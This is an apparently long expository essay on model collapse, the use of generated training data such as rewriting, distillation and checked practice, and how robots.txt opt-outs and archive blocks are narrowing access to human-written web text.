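A web crawl contains text from many companies' models, while most early experiments trained one model on its own output. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) drew a network with an arrow from each source to every model that trains on its output. They call a source stable if it never changes, like a body of human data or a model that its developer has stopped updating.

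They proved that a model stays sound if everything it learns from can be traced back to a stable source, but collapses if it learns, even indirectly, from a group of models that train only on one another. Collapse here means that the model's error becomes infinitely larger than it would have been with the same amount of human data.

Suppose three models train only on one another's output, and a fourth trains on human data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if human data makes up most of the fourth model's training set. In another example, adding one link to a network makes a stable source model train on the output of a model that learns from it, and every model in the network collapses.

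The condition for collapse is strict, because a modest, steady supply of human data into the group prevents it, and the large developers all still use human text. The risk is more plausible in isolated fields. Wu and colleagues mention medical models that train on artificial patient records, and a small language in which nearly all new pages are machine translations could come close to meeting the condition. Their proofs concern fairly simple statistical models over an unlimited number of rounds, so they don't show how soon a language model would degrade.

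Diversity among the models may also help. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) compared groups of models with a single model, in a set-up based on Shumailov and colleagues', and found that diversity reduces the damage. But Wu and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that models become more alike when they learn from one another, so this protection could wear off.

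### Damage that an average hides

A model can improve on average while getting worse at skills it was already bad at. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, on accumulated machine-written exercises. They used a method from educational testing to estimate its mastery of individual skills from its answers to school mathematics problems. The model got better at some skills it was already good at, such as problems about money, and worse at some weak ones, such as algebra and scheduling.

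This is later-stage training on exercises, not pretraining on the web, and the published example covers one model and one test. It still fits the mechanism, because a model asked to write its own exercises tends to produce the kind it can already solve, so its weak skills get less practice. In Luo and colleagues' comparison of methods, training on exercises generated in a simple way slightly raised average scores for all three models tested, so anyone who looked only at the average would have approved the data.

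### Evidence from recent crawls

The experiments so far train models on machine output in artificial loops. The available evidence doesn't settle the more direct question of whether a web crawl from 2026 makes worse training data than one from 2021.

Some of the evidence is reassuring. Most of the models that Öncel and colleagues trained on recent web pages improved, so the new pages were evidently useful, at least after filtering. The public datasets that Patel and Han tested kept improving up to 2025, but better selection could easily have made up for worse source text. It would also help if large models can tolerate junk data, but Mohri and colleagues showed this only on pages from before 2023.

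Dolezal and colleagues found greater similarity among machine-written pages, which suggests a loss of variety. But they didn't train models on the pages, so they couldn't say how much this would matter for a later model.

Comparing a model trained on an older crawl with one trained on a newer crawl wouldn't isolate the effect of machine text, because the newer crawl also covers newer subjects and lacks sites that have since blocked crawlers. A better test would train three models on a single recent crawl: one on all of it, one without the pages that a detector flags as machine-written, and one with the same number of pages removed at random. If the second model did no better than the third, machine text would not be especially harmful. Researchers would need to repeat the test at several model sizes, since a filter can help a small model and hurt a large one.

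Web text also differs from the output in the laboratory loops because people often choose what to publish. A programmer who posts a chatbot's answer only after checking that it works adds information the model didn't have, while a company that publishes thousands of unread product descriptions adds almost none. Both kinds of text count the same way toward the share of machine text in a crawl.

### How to check a corpus

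Judging the danger starts with the mix of text that the model will actually train on, which can be very different from the mix in the archive. This requires knowing whether older human text stays in the training set and how much of it there is, then estimating the machine share separately for each language, subject and year, correcting for detector errors. An overall share of 24% could hide a small language in which machines write nearly everything. The source of the machine text also matters, because a closed loop is more dangerous than output from models that still learn from people.

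A high share of machine-generated text doesn't by itself show that a corpus is bad for training. *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (2026) forecasts that, at a training budget of 10²² operations, loss is lowest when 32% of the data consists of deliberate rewrites. On most benchmarks, a model trained with that share beat one trained without rewrites. Text that a developer chose to have rewritten differs from machine output that a crawler happens to collect, so the two need to be counted separately.

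The next step is to test the filter with the three-way comparison of all pages, flagged pages removed, and random pages removed. Luo and colleagues cite work in which filtering out detected machine text reduced collapse, and other work in which checking the content prevented it. A detector is the right tool for preserving human style, but an accuracy check is better for a manual or a medical page. The pages the filter removes should also be checked. Pangram's open model wrongly flagged many older bilingual pages, so a strict filter could remove the languages it is supposed to protect.

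In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) recommend watching a model's output for several signs of lost variety: the most common tokens become more probable, the number of distinct phrases falls, and scores on rare people, places and other entities get worse. The count of distinct phrases is the least reliable of these because a failing model can invent new phrases, as in the jackrabbit example, which would have raised the count.

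Scores on rare facts and on held-out human writing from small languages and obscure fields are less likely to mislead, but they need large tests. If a model's score on rare facts falls from 30% to 28%, it can take about 4,000 questions to distinguish the fall from chance. Evaluators should compare each skill or subject separately, and repeat the comparison with more data and with the next generation of models.

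It makes sense to call a corpus unsafe for a particular use if including machine text makes the model worse on rare human material, and if that loss either persists as the dataset grows or worsens from one model generation to the next. Requiring the model to match one trained on the same amount of purely human text is too strict a test, because that much human text may not exist.

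## Replacing human material with generated data and practice

The experiments that produce model collapse use model output that nobody has checked or selected. Developers who deliberately create training data use other methods, such as rewriting human pages, copying a stronger model, or keeping only the answers that pass a test. A model's unselected output contains nothing new about the world, so the value of each method depends on where it gets new information.

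### Where new information can come from

A model's output depends on its weights, the prompt and some random numbers. The weights came from the training data, and random numbers hold no facts. If the prompt adds nothing either, a result from information theory called the data-processing inequality applies:

I(world; output) ≤ I(world; training data)

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Processing data can lose information about the world but can't add any. If nothing in the training data gives the opening hours of a bakery in Quimper, a million pages of generated text won't reveal them.

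Generated text can still be useful. A model may learn a fact more easily from a clear table than from a rambling paragraph, even though both contain it. Computation is also valuable, because even though the product of two ten-digit numbers follows from the rules of arithmetic, someone still has to work it out.

Generated data gains new information when something outside the model affects it, such as a human-written page in the prompt, a search engine, a laboratory instrument, or a test that rejects wrong answers. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt. If it makes 64 independent attempts, the chance that at least one is right is 96% (1 − 0.95^64). A checker adds information the model lacks by identifying which attempts are right, and training on the answers that pass improves the model.

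Nvidia's open-source tool for generating data has a separate component for each of these jobs. *NeMo Data Designer* (Greco, Mulepati and colleagues, 2026) describes "seed" columns that bring in existing documents, validators that run code or check formats, language models that act as judges, and connections to outside tools. The tool also has samplers, which draw a topic or a type of reader at random. These make the output more varied, but only in the ways the designer thought to list.

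### Rewriting human pages

Rephrasing is the method closest to ordinary pretraining. A language model rewrites web pages, for example in the style of Wikipedia or as questions and answers, and the developer mixes the rewritten pages with ordinary ones.

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of web and synthetic text. With larger amounts of data, models trained on one third rephrased text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone. Models trained only on rephrased text were no faster than those trained only on web text. The best share of rephrased text was around 30%.

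A gain like that would greatly reduce the amount of human writing a developer needs. If training used to take 100 billion tokens of web pages and the mixture takes 20 billion, about 13 billion of those are human pages and 7 billion are rewrites of other human pages. If a rewrite is about as long as its original, the developer has used 20 billion tokens of human writing, a fifth of the old amount.

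However, Kang and colleagues started from unfiltered web pages, so some of the gain may come from cleaning up bad text, which an ordinary filter would also do. Their projections also suggest that synthetic data helps large models less than small ones.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, made a harder comparison, between generated data and well-filtered web text. For *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) generated over a trillion tokens and trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on 21 billion tokens each. The table gives average scores over 12 tests, which are low because the models are small.

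| Pages rewritten as | Rewrites alone | Half rewrites, half original pages |
|---|---|---|
| Maths problems with solutions | 15.2 | 15.3 |
| Tables with a question | 13.7 | 14.8 |
| Questions and answers | 13.1 | 14.5 |
| Tutorials | 12.3 | 14.3 |

The original pages alone scored 11.8, and DCLM, the best filtered web dataset in the comparison, scored 13.8. So rewriting helped even without the original pages, and adding them back usually raised scores further. For maths problems, the difference between the two columns is too small to distinguish from chance.

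Hugging Face's advice from these experiments is to "always mix with original data". Adding the original pages mainly restores everyday common sense. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, training with table rewrites gave a score of 7.7, compared with 9.3 for DCLM. However, the same rewrites raised a reading-comprehension score by almost 19 points. The HellaSwag score was probably lower because people mention in passing how kitchens, children and weather behave, and a rewriter looking for the main facts leaves those remarks out.

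Niklaus and colleagues got the best results when 60–80% of the text was synthetic, about twice the share that Kang and colleagues recommend. But Kang and colleagues measured how well models predict human writing, while Niklaus and colleagues used tests that consist largely of questions, much like the rewritten pages. A developer who wants a model to understand how people write should probably stay closer to 30%.

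Both teams found that using a larger model to rewrite text rarely gives better results. Kang and colleagues got no benefit from a 70-billion-parameter model over one with 8 billion, and Niklaus and colleagues found that 1 billion was enough for most prompts. If rewriting worked by adding information from the rewriting model, the larger models should have done much better. The information seems to come from the human page, and rewriting makes it easier to learn.

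Rewriting also makes use of pages that filters discard. In one test by Niklaus and colleagues, unaltered low-quality pages scored 8.8 and high-quality pages scored 11.8. An equal mix of high-quality pages and rewritten low-quality pages scored 13.0. Rewriting extends the supply of human text but still requires a lot of it. The researchers' final dataset contains 1.35 billion rewrites in four formats, or about 340 million human pages if each page appears in every format.

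Developers now use generated text on a very large scale. The American company Arcee trained its open model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens, according to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026). These came from a 20-trillion-token mix that included over 8 trillion generated tokens. Depending on which 3 trillion tokens Arcee left out, roughly 30% to 50% of the training text was synthetic. That doesn't mean the model needed 30% to 50% less human writing, because generated text that rewrites a human page still depends on that page.

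### Writing lessons from seed documents

A developer can also give a model only a topic or a short source and ask it to write new material, such as a textbook chapter. This uses less human text per generated token, and the results depend heavily on what the source contains.

Kang and colleagues gave their generator keywords from web pages and had it write textbook chapters of about 450 tokens. The keywords supplied only subjects, so the facts had to come from the generator's weights. Models trained only on these textbooks had notably higher loss on human text than models trained on the web. A mixture with one third textbooks reached lower loss than web text alone after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds did worse than web text alone. Kang and colleagues think the textbook results fit what research on model collapse predicts, even though they trained only one generation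 of models.

Full documents make much better seeds. *It's All Training* (2026), from the French company PleIAs and several universities, describes a dataset called SYNTH, which starts from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One model reads a section of an article and writes questions about it, with the difficulty, language and type of user drawn at random. A second model receives each question with the section and a similar paragraph from elsewhere, then writes its reasoning and an answer. A fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, because a model trained only on confident answers learns to always answer confidently.

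In this way, about 80 million tokens of Wikipedia became nearly 80 billion tokens of training text. A model with 600 million parameters, trained on two passes through that text, scored only 4.7 points below Qwen3-0.6B on multiple-choice tests and 0.7 points below it on open questions. Alibaba trained Qwen3-0.6B on about 36 trillion tokens.

The seeds limit what the model can know. *It's All Training* notes that a model trained on articles about elephants doesn't learn about giraffes. The researchers asked their largest model about 600 well-written Wikipedia articles that weren't seeds. It declined to answer for 67% of them, compared with 20% of the seed articles. When it did answer, 62% of the checkable facts were right, compared with 82% for the seeds. A model trained on web text declined only 7% of the time and got 81% right.

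The figure of 80 million tokens also leaves out most of the human writing involved. The researchers built both helper models on existing models and trained them on examples from a leading commercial model. The existing models and the commercial one had already learned English, and much else, from human text. SYNTH's seeds also favour what English-speaking Wikipedia contributors consider important, even in the fifth of the dataset that is in other languages. Its creators recommend adding seeds that people wrote in those languages, which for Breton would mean finding more human-written text.

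It isn't clear that this recipe beats good web text. In the SYNTH researchers' own tests, models trained this way scored 11 to 17 points higher than models trained on Wikipedia or educational PDFs. When Niklaus and colleagues tested the 2025 release of SYNTH, it scored 10.0, well below DCLM's 13.8. The two teams used different comparison datasets and tests.

The method seems most useful for a specialised field with good documents but few conversations to learn from. The SYNTH team generated 460 million tokens of exercises from about 93 million tokens of telecommunications standards and encyclopedia articles. The method still depended on engineers to write the standards. Accuracy on a telecommunications exam rose from 41.6% to 56.7%.

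A more radical approach uses generated data with no human content. In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) generated 65 million tokens from 1,000 small neural networks with random weights. The sequences have patterns but no meaning, so they can prepare a model to find patterns in a sequence but can't teach it words. A model trained on them first learned faster from text afterwards. When the researchers replaced 15% of the training sequences with random tokens, a billion-parameter model needed up to 49% less natural text to reach the same loss than one without this training. The saving would probably be smaller on cleaner data.

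### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a developer records a strong model's answers to questions, and often its reasoning, then trains another model to imitate them. Distillation is very effective and widely used. Hugging Face reports that it did almost all the later training of its SmolLM3 model on output from models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and that the Chinese company Z.ai generated 500 billion tokens of reasoning for its GLM-4.5 model.

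Distillation gives the student model information it didn't have, but the teacher model already had that information and had to get it from somewhere. The best model has no better model to copy. The student can also pick up the teacher's false statements.

Distillation also makes human writing look less important than it is. A student model could learn Breton grammar entirely from a teacher model's explanations, and a summary of the student's training data might list no human writing in Breton. But the teacher would have learned the grammar from human writing, and the student's Breton would stay the same as the teacher's until someone collected more Breton text written by people.

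Developers can add information during distillation by checking what the teacher produces. For *JoyAI-LLM Flash*, JD.com's developers had DeepSeek V3.2 solve science and mathematics problems, and kept a solution only if it matched a known answer or agreed with the majority of several attempts. Known answers add outside information, but majority votes don't, because all the votes come from the same model. If the model is right 40% of the time, voting will usually find the right answer when its mistakes are scattered, but will usually select the wrong one when it makes one particular mistake 45% of the time.

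### Practising on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own successful attempts, offers the best chance of going beyond what people have written. Over many rounds, the model can reach solutions that no one has published.

Practice still requires a model that occasionally succeeds. If the success rate were one in a million instead of 5%, 64 attempts per problem would find a right answer for only about 0.006% of problems, leaving almost nothing to learn from. Models usually reach a high enough success rate through pretraining on human text.

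Practice also needs problems, but a small number can be turned into many. The SYNTH team took about 3,000 arithmetic templates, changed the numbers at random and had a program recalculate the answers. A model can also write its own problems. In experiments by Luo and colleagues, a program identified a model's weak skills, had the model write questions about them, and selected questions on which the model's plausible answers disagreed. A stronger outside model then supplied checked answers. For one model of 4 billion parameters, the average score on four reasoning tests rose from 71.1 to 72.9, compared with 71.9 after training on human data. An older method, in which the model wrote more questions like the ones it had seen, reached 71.5. The gains are small, but they suggest that human exercises aren't always the best practice material when answers can be checked.

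Mathematics shows how far generated data may replace human material. A proof checker such as Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the ones before it, whether a person or a machine wrote it. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated proof that the exponent of matrix multiplication is exactly 9/4, with the exponent formalised in Lean. Many researchers had expected the answer to be 2, so the model can't have been repeating the accepted view. AI also helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis that month.

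Practice alone can't be credited with these results. Developers haven't published enough about their training for anyone to separate the effect of practice from that of better pretraining, and OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows rapid improvement over the same period. People also contributed a lot. In October the company Axiom Math announced a computer-checked version of the classification of finite simple groups, which dozens of AI agents completed in 24 days. The agents worked from a human proof of about 15,000 pages and exposed errors in it. AI-assisted searches for elliptic curves of high rank broke several records in 2026 using a technique that the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006.

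Still, proofs that nobody had found before are strong evidence that a model can do more than recombine what people have already worked out. But mathematics is an unusually favourable case, because the answers follow from definitions people have agreed on, and a model with enough computing power can search for them without new data about the world. It can't work out the result of last week's council election in Quimper that way, and has to get it from an outside source.

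### Where no program can check the answer

Many of the things people want from a model are at least as hard to check as the election. Checking local knowledge, such as which road floods in winter, requires a resident or a sensor. A new slang word means what people use it to mean, so the only way to check its meaning is to observe how they use it. Humour and tact have no automatic test either.

Developers often use another language model as the judge in such cases, and this can work surprisingly well. In *Human or Synthetic?*, Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine judgements as training data at equal cost. They estimated that having a person choose the better of two replies costs about $1.30, while having models write a conversation and choose the better reply costs about one cent. A developer with $400 can therefore buy about 300 human examples or 39,000 synthetic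 ones.

At every budget up to $1,000, synthetic data from machine judgements did as well as human data or better. It gave most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then stopped helping. Human data kept improving results, and $13,000 worth of it beat the best synthetic result on general helpfulness for two of the three models, but it never caught up on summarising. So synthetic data is clearly the better buy for a developer without much money.

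A language model also judged which trained model gave better replies, which is a weakness of the experiment, though one that is hard to avoid in this area. Banerjee and colleagues compared this judge with two members of their own team on 50 pairs of replies for each task. The judge agreed with each person between 66% and 78% of the time. The two people agreed with each other on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summaries, where chance would give 50%. A program can't check which summary is better if two careful readers can hardly agree on it. One widely used human dataset also did much worse than another, so human judgements aren't automatically good data either.

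Some evidence suggests that training on checkable material also helps with other kinds of tasks. In Hugging Face's experiments, rewriting pages as maths problems raised reading comprehension scores by 11 points compared with DCLM, but lowered scores on everyday common sense. When the SYNTH team retrained their 600-million-parameter model without the written-out reasoning, scores fell by 9 to 10 points on a test of avoiding common misconceptions and on one about nuclear engineering, while recall of facts hardly changed. Training on reasoning seems to help a model use information it has already learned, including in fields without a checker, but it doesn't supply missing facts.

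Both results come from small models trained to imitate worked examples, so they are only indirect evidence about reinforcement learning. A direct test would use reinforcement learning to train a large model on mathematics and code alone, then have people compare letters of condolence it wrote before and after the training.

### Whether generated stories and conversations stay varied

Generated text tends to repeat itself even when each piece is fine on its own. Niklaus and colleagues examined 10,000 maths problems from each of several models. Of Qwen 3's problems, 7,619 began with the same word, "Problem:", while SmolLM2's had 1,897 different openings. SmolLM2's text made better training data, even though only 68% of its outputs in a smaller sample had both a problem and a solution, compared with all of Qwen 3's.

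This is evidence about form more than ideas, since identical headings can introduce very different problems. But the SYNTH team had the same trouble with substance. When they asked a single large model for questions, they got a narrow range of phrasings and formats, even with rotated instructions. To avoid this, they had to train a question-writing model and vary six properties at random. Kang and colleagues found that rephrased and textbook text covered a slightly narrower range of words than web text does.

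The best evidence on stories and conversations also comes from Hugging Face, which rewrote web pages as narratives, discussions and commentaries in addition to the formats in the table. None of these did better than DCLM, and all of them did worse on everyday common sense, which one might hope stories would teach. These tests measure how useful the text is for training a small model, and don't compare generated fiction with human fiction directly. The results do fit the earlier finding that machine-written web pages are more alike than human ones.

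Developers can force more variety by asking for different characters, settings and styles. Banerjee and colleagues, for example, gave their generator a randomly chosen persona for each conversation. Making the model's word choices more random doesn't help much. Luo and colleagues found that it changed the surface of the questions without making them more useful. A list of personas can include a Breton fisherman only if someone thinks of one, and what he would say still has to come from the model's training data, which has little material on such uncommon people.

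### A starting aid or a lasting record

There is a good case for seeing human data mainly as a starting aid. People learn to speak from others but can later discover mathematics that nobody taught them. Rewriting and seeds already get much more out of each human page, and practice with a checker has produced new mathematics. More and more work can be checked by running a program, an experiment or a robot, and the results are new information that doesn't depend on people choosing to write. Even for matters of taste, cheap machine judgements beat human ones at most of the budgets that Banerjee and colleagues tried. On this view, existing human material is enough to get a model started, and after that the model needs feedback from the world.

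The opposing case is that people are part of the world models have to learn about, and the part users care about most. An experiment can show whether a drug lowers blood pressure, but not whether patients think the side effects are worth it. Machine judges learned their standards from human writing and choices, so they can apply those standards easily but cannot detect when people's standards change. A judge trained on everything people wrote up to 2026 would still apply 2026 tastes ten years later, and correcting it would require new human speech, writing and choices.

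The first view is right about quantity and about most of mathematics and programming, where generated data is already used heavily. The second is right about freshness and about what people value, but that doesn't mean models will need trillions of new human tokens. A few thousand well-chosen human judgements might be enough to update a judge model, and a company could collect them from its own users without making them public.

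Researchers could measure how many new human ratings a machine judge needs to keep agreeing with people. They could freeze a judge today and have new groups of people rate fresh jokes, letters and stories every year. If the judge's agreement with them did not drop, the old human record would be staying useful longer than its defenders expect. If it did, the researchers could retrain copies of the judge on different amounts of new human ratings and see how many were needed to restore the agreement.

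## Keeping the human record open and identifiable

Old human writing can stay useful for many years, but only to developers who can obtain it and distinguish it from machine-generated text. Both have become harder since 2023, because many owners have closed their sites to AI crawlers, the programs that download web pages, and recent web collections contain a lot of machine-generated text.

### How opt-out signals work

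The usual opt-out signal is robots.txt, a text file at the top level of a website. It names a crawler and lists the addresses the crawler should avoid. A single slash stands for the whole site, and an asterisk in place of a name stands for every crawler. OpenAI's training crawler is called GPTBot, Anthropic's is ClaudeBot and Common Crawl's is CCBot.

The robots.txt file dates from the 1990s, and it lets an owner say who may visit but not what they may do with the pages. An owner who welcomes search engines and university researchers but objects to AI training has to know the name of every training crawler and keep the list up to date. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) found that 4.5% of websites tried to block Anthropic under names the company said weren't its own. Newer signals haven't helped much. The IPTC, a standards body for news publishers, recommends thirteen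 techniques in *AI preferences and opt-out signals*. A "noai" tag that owners can add to a page appears on fewer than 0.2% of popular sites.

Robots.txt is a request that crawlers can ignore, though those of the large companies mostly obey it. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) cites two tests in which the crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl complied. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) summarises research that found only moderate compliance among AI bots in general, partly because some impersonate other bots.

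Even a company that honors opt-outs may end up with text from a site that opted out. OpenAI uses one crawler, GPTBot, to collect training data and another, ChatGPT-User, to fetch pages when someone asks a question. If a site blocks only GPTBot, its text can still appear in a conversation, and OpenAI lists users' conversations among its training sources.

### What the audits found

Longpre and colleagues carried out the best-known audit of these restrictions. They studied 14,000 web domains used in three public training sets, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of the domains supplied the most text, and the other 10,000 were a random sample. They used the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of old web pages, to get monthly copies of each site's robots.txt file and terms of service back to 2016.

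Between April 2023 and April 2024, robots.txt files newly restricted more than 5% of the tokens in the three datasets and more than 25% of the tokens from the most important domains. News sites changed most, with the restricted share of news tokens from those domains rising from 3% to nearly 45%. Terms of service restricted 45% of C4.

Longpre and colleagues counted a token as restricted if its site blocked at least one of several AI organisations, most often OpenAI, so a restricted token may still be open to others. Among the most important domains in C4, OpenAI's crawlers had lost access to 25.9% of the tokens, Common Crawl's to 13.3% and Meta's to 4.1%. The restrictions behind the 45% figure also mostly predate the AI boom. Restrictions in terms of service grew by a relative 26–53% over the year, so they must already have covered about 30–36% of C4 in 2023. Few automatic crawlers follow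 such terms, though a court might take them into account.

Developers already have copies of the restricted text. C4 comes from a crawl in April 2019, and editing a robots.txt file in 2024 doesn't delete existing copies. The restrictions cut developers off from what these sites publish next, and cut newcomers off from the older pages too.

Nobody seems to have repeated the audit's count by tokens, but several later counts cover websites. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti checked the million most visited sites in September 2025. Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, covers 11,100 landing pages in *State of Web Access 2026* (2026). Elbeyoglu (2026), in *Monthly AI Crawler Report*, relays figures from Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites.

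| Source | Sites | Date | Share that block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top million | September 2025 | 10.6% (GPTBot, whole site) |
| Bouchaud and Ramaciotti | Top thousand | September 2025 | 25.2% (GPTBot, whole site) |
| Zyte | 11,100 landing pages | 2026 | 12.7% (any AI crawler by name) |
| Elbeyoglu | 4,468 robots.txt files of top domains | November 2026 | 12.1% (GPTBot, whole site) |
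| Elbeyoglu | The same files | November 2026 | 21.5% (GPTBot, at least some pages) |
| IPTC | Sites it monitors | 2026 | 41.3% (CCBot, whole site) |

Zyte reports that another 27.2% of sites block all bots, which would mean that nearly four in ten keep AI crawlers out. I doubt this, because Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4.0% of sites block Google's search crawler, and a ban on all bots covers Google too unless the owner adds an exception. Zyte may be including sites that close only a few pages, so 12.7% is the safer figure.

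Complete blocks may have stopped spreading for now. In Cloudflare's data, 549 robots.txt files blocked GPTBot from the whole site on 9 November 2026, and 542 did on 30 November. Over the same three weeks, the number of files that blocked it from only part of a site rose from 205 to 417.

Site owners are relying more on technical barriers, which work whether or not a crawler follows the site's instructions. Servers refused outright 5.9% of requests from AI bots in January 2026 and 13.0% by November. Elbeyoglu points out that the data don't show whether site owners chose these refusals or a security product made them by default.

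### What the closures do to the data

Whether a site blocks crawlers depends heavily on what it publishes. In Zyte's sample, 64% of newspapers banned at least one AI crawler by name, compared with 1% of facilities-management companies, which publish little text worth protecting. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied 3,668 news outlets rated by the website Media Bias/Fact Check. They found that 55.4% of outlets rated high for factual reporting blocked GPTBot, compared with 3.7% of those rated low.

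Careful journalism will therefore make up a smaller share of the data collected by a developer who obeys robots.txt. This may already be visible in FineWeb, an English dataset made from Common Crawl. Outlets with a high factual rating supplied 0.46% of its tokens in an early 2020 release and 0.26% in a 2025 one. Much else changed in those five years, so the blocks may not be the main cause.

The effect on educational text is less clear. More than 20% of the older tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a subset chosen for educational value, come from domains that now bar Common Crawl from the same pages. Despite these restrictions, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found no decline in the quality of new crawls. The share of FineWeb that passes the test for educational value rose from 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. But the test relies on software that Hugging Face trained to imitate a language model's ratings. A machine-written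 tutorial could easily pass it, so the rise doesn't prove that people are still publishing as much good teaching material.

Some website owners deliberately serve junk text to crawlers. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traced 564 such documents into Common Crawl but only one page into FineWeb. However, its tests suggest that common filters select text by its form and could let more junk through.

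### Who else gets shut out

Restrictions meant for the largest AI companies often do more harm to everyone else. A big company can run its own crawler or sign a licence. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the Wall Street Journal, the Washington Post and Le Monde all allow OpenAI's crawlers because of licensing deals but block other AI crawlers. A university group or a small company usually depends on Common Crawl, which many site owners block because others train AI on its files. More than 10,000 research articles cite Common Crawl, many of them about subjects other than AI.

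Google is in an unusually strong position because few site owners can risk disappearing from its search results. In *Google's AI advantage*, Cloudflare reports that nearly seven times as many of its customers blocked other popular AI crawlers as blocked Google's main crawler. Cloudflare sells the blocking tool, but its finding is consistent with the robots.txt counts.

The Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, has had the most public trouble keeping its record open. It has saved copies of web pages since 1996 and passed a trillion pages in October 2025. More than 340 American news sites, most of them local, now block its crawlers, as Fines Schlumberger (2026) reports in *L'enclosure des communs numériques sous la pression de l'IA*. An earlier count, cited in Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*, found 241. Publishers fear that AI companies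 will take their articles from the archive without paying. The forum site Reddit, which sells access to its posts, blocks the archive for a similar reason.

No publisher has shown that AI developers took its articles from the Internet Archive. According to the Archive's account of the dispute, Andrew Deck, who reported the story for Nieman Lab, said most publishers were acting as a precaution. The New York Times began blocking one of the Archive's crawlers in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so AI can't be its only motive. But the fear has some basis. Longpre and colleagues note that developers have trained on data from the Archive before, and publishers can hardly be expected to wait until their articles have been taken.

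The blocks harm people who want to know what a page used to say. In 2024 the Pew Research Center found that 38% of web pages from 2013 had disappeared. The Internet Archive estimates that it has preserved about 15% of the pages that vanish, so it was missing most of them even before the blocks. Local newspapers are a particularly bad loss for a training archive because they are often the only written source on a town.

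The Archive also helps establish which text people wrote. An independent copy dated 2019 is strong evidence that no chatbot wrote the page. Longpre and colleagues needed the Archive to trace the restrictions, and Dolezal and colleagues needed it to find the earliest version of each page when they estimated the machine-written share of new websites. If publishers shut it out, later researchers will find it harder to date those publishers' pages.

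Server costs are another reason for sites to restrict access, even when they want people to reuse their work. Bandwidth use at Wikimedia Commons, the media library behind Wikipedia, has risen by 50% since January 2024, mainly because of AI crawlers. Bots account for 35% of page views but 65% of the most expensive traffic. Human readers mostly want the same few popular pages, which are stored on nearby servers, while bots go through obscure pages that have to come from the central servers. A free licence lets developers copy the files but doesn't determine who pays for the bandwidth.

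### Ways to pick out human text

Developers can identify human text in several ways, and each one gives something up.

The simplest method is to use only text captured before late 2022. Common Crawl's archive goes back to 2008, so a developer can get a great deal of this text free. The capture date has to come from the archive, because anyone can put a false date on a page. The drawback is that this text becomes more out of date every year.

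Openly licensed collections avoid most disputes about permission. Common Pile has about a trillion tokens, all in English. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of about two trillion tokens, including at least 10 billion in each of nine languages. It contains government records, scientific papers, code, and books and newspapers whose copyright has expired. Two trillion tokens are enough to train a model with 100 billion parameters by the rule of 20 tokens per parameter, but recent large models train on about 15 times as many.

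Common Corpus adds a lot of variety for its size. When Langlais and colleagues compared it with the thousand largest domains in FineWeb, fewer than 2% of the pages overlapped. Many libraries and public bodies publish their holdings as large PDF files that ordinary crawlers miss. But most of the books and newspapers are out of copyright, many of them from the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, and scanning has introduced errors. A model trained mainly on this part of the collection would learn outdated views on subjects such as medicine and marriage. An open licence doesn't prove that a person wrote the work, since people can release generated code or papers under one.

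A developer who wants recent text can favour well-established institutions. American government and university sites, for example, had far less machine text than .com sites in Visokay and colleagues' sample. But many other well-established sites have closed to crawlers. In Longpre and colleagues' audit, half of the 2,000 largest domains in each training set were news sites or periodicals, while 71% of the random sample were the websites of organisations or individuals. The small sites are much easier to crawl but have more machine text, and a developer who excludes them all loses the websites of rabbit breeders and village choirs as well as spam.

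Labels could help developers identify human writing if they were reliable. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark generated content in some circumstances, but a mark can be lost when somebody copies the text or converts the file, and people who want to pass off machine text as their own have a reason to remove it. A missing mark is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote the text. It would be more useful to developers if a newspaper or university labeled work that it could vouch was written by a named person. This takes staff time, and the label is only as reliable as the institution's knowledge of how its authors work.

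That leaves detectors, which can cover any page but make mistakes, especially on edited text and in languages other than English.

### Microsoft's MAI-Thinking-1

In June 2026 Microsoft released a model that tests how far a developer can get with human text alone. Its technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, describes a model that has about a trillion parameters and uses 35 billion of them for each token. Microsoft AI pretrained it on 30 trillion tokens without any synthetic text. It used the same sources for a further 3.55 trillion tokens of training, mostly to strengthen reasoning and prepare the model for long documents.

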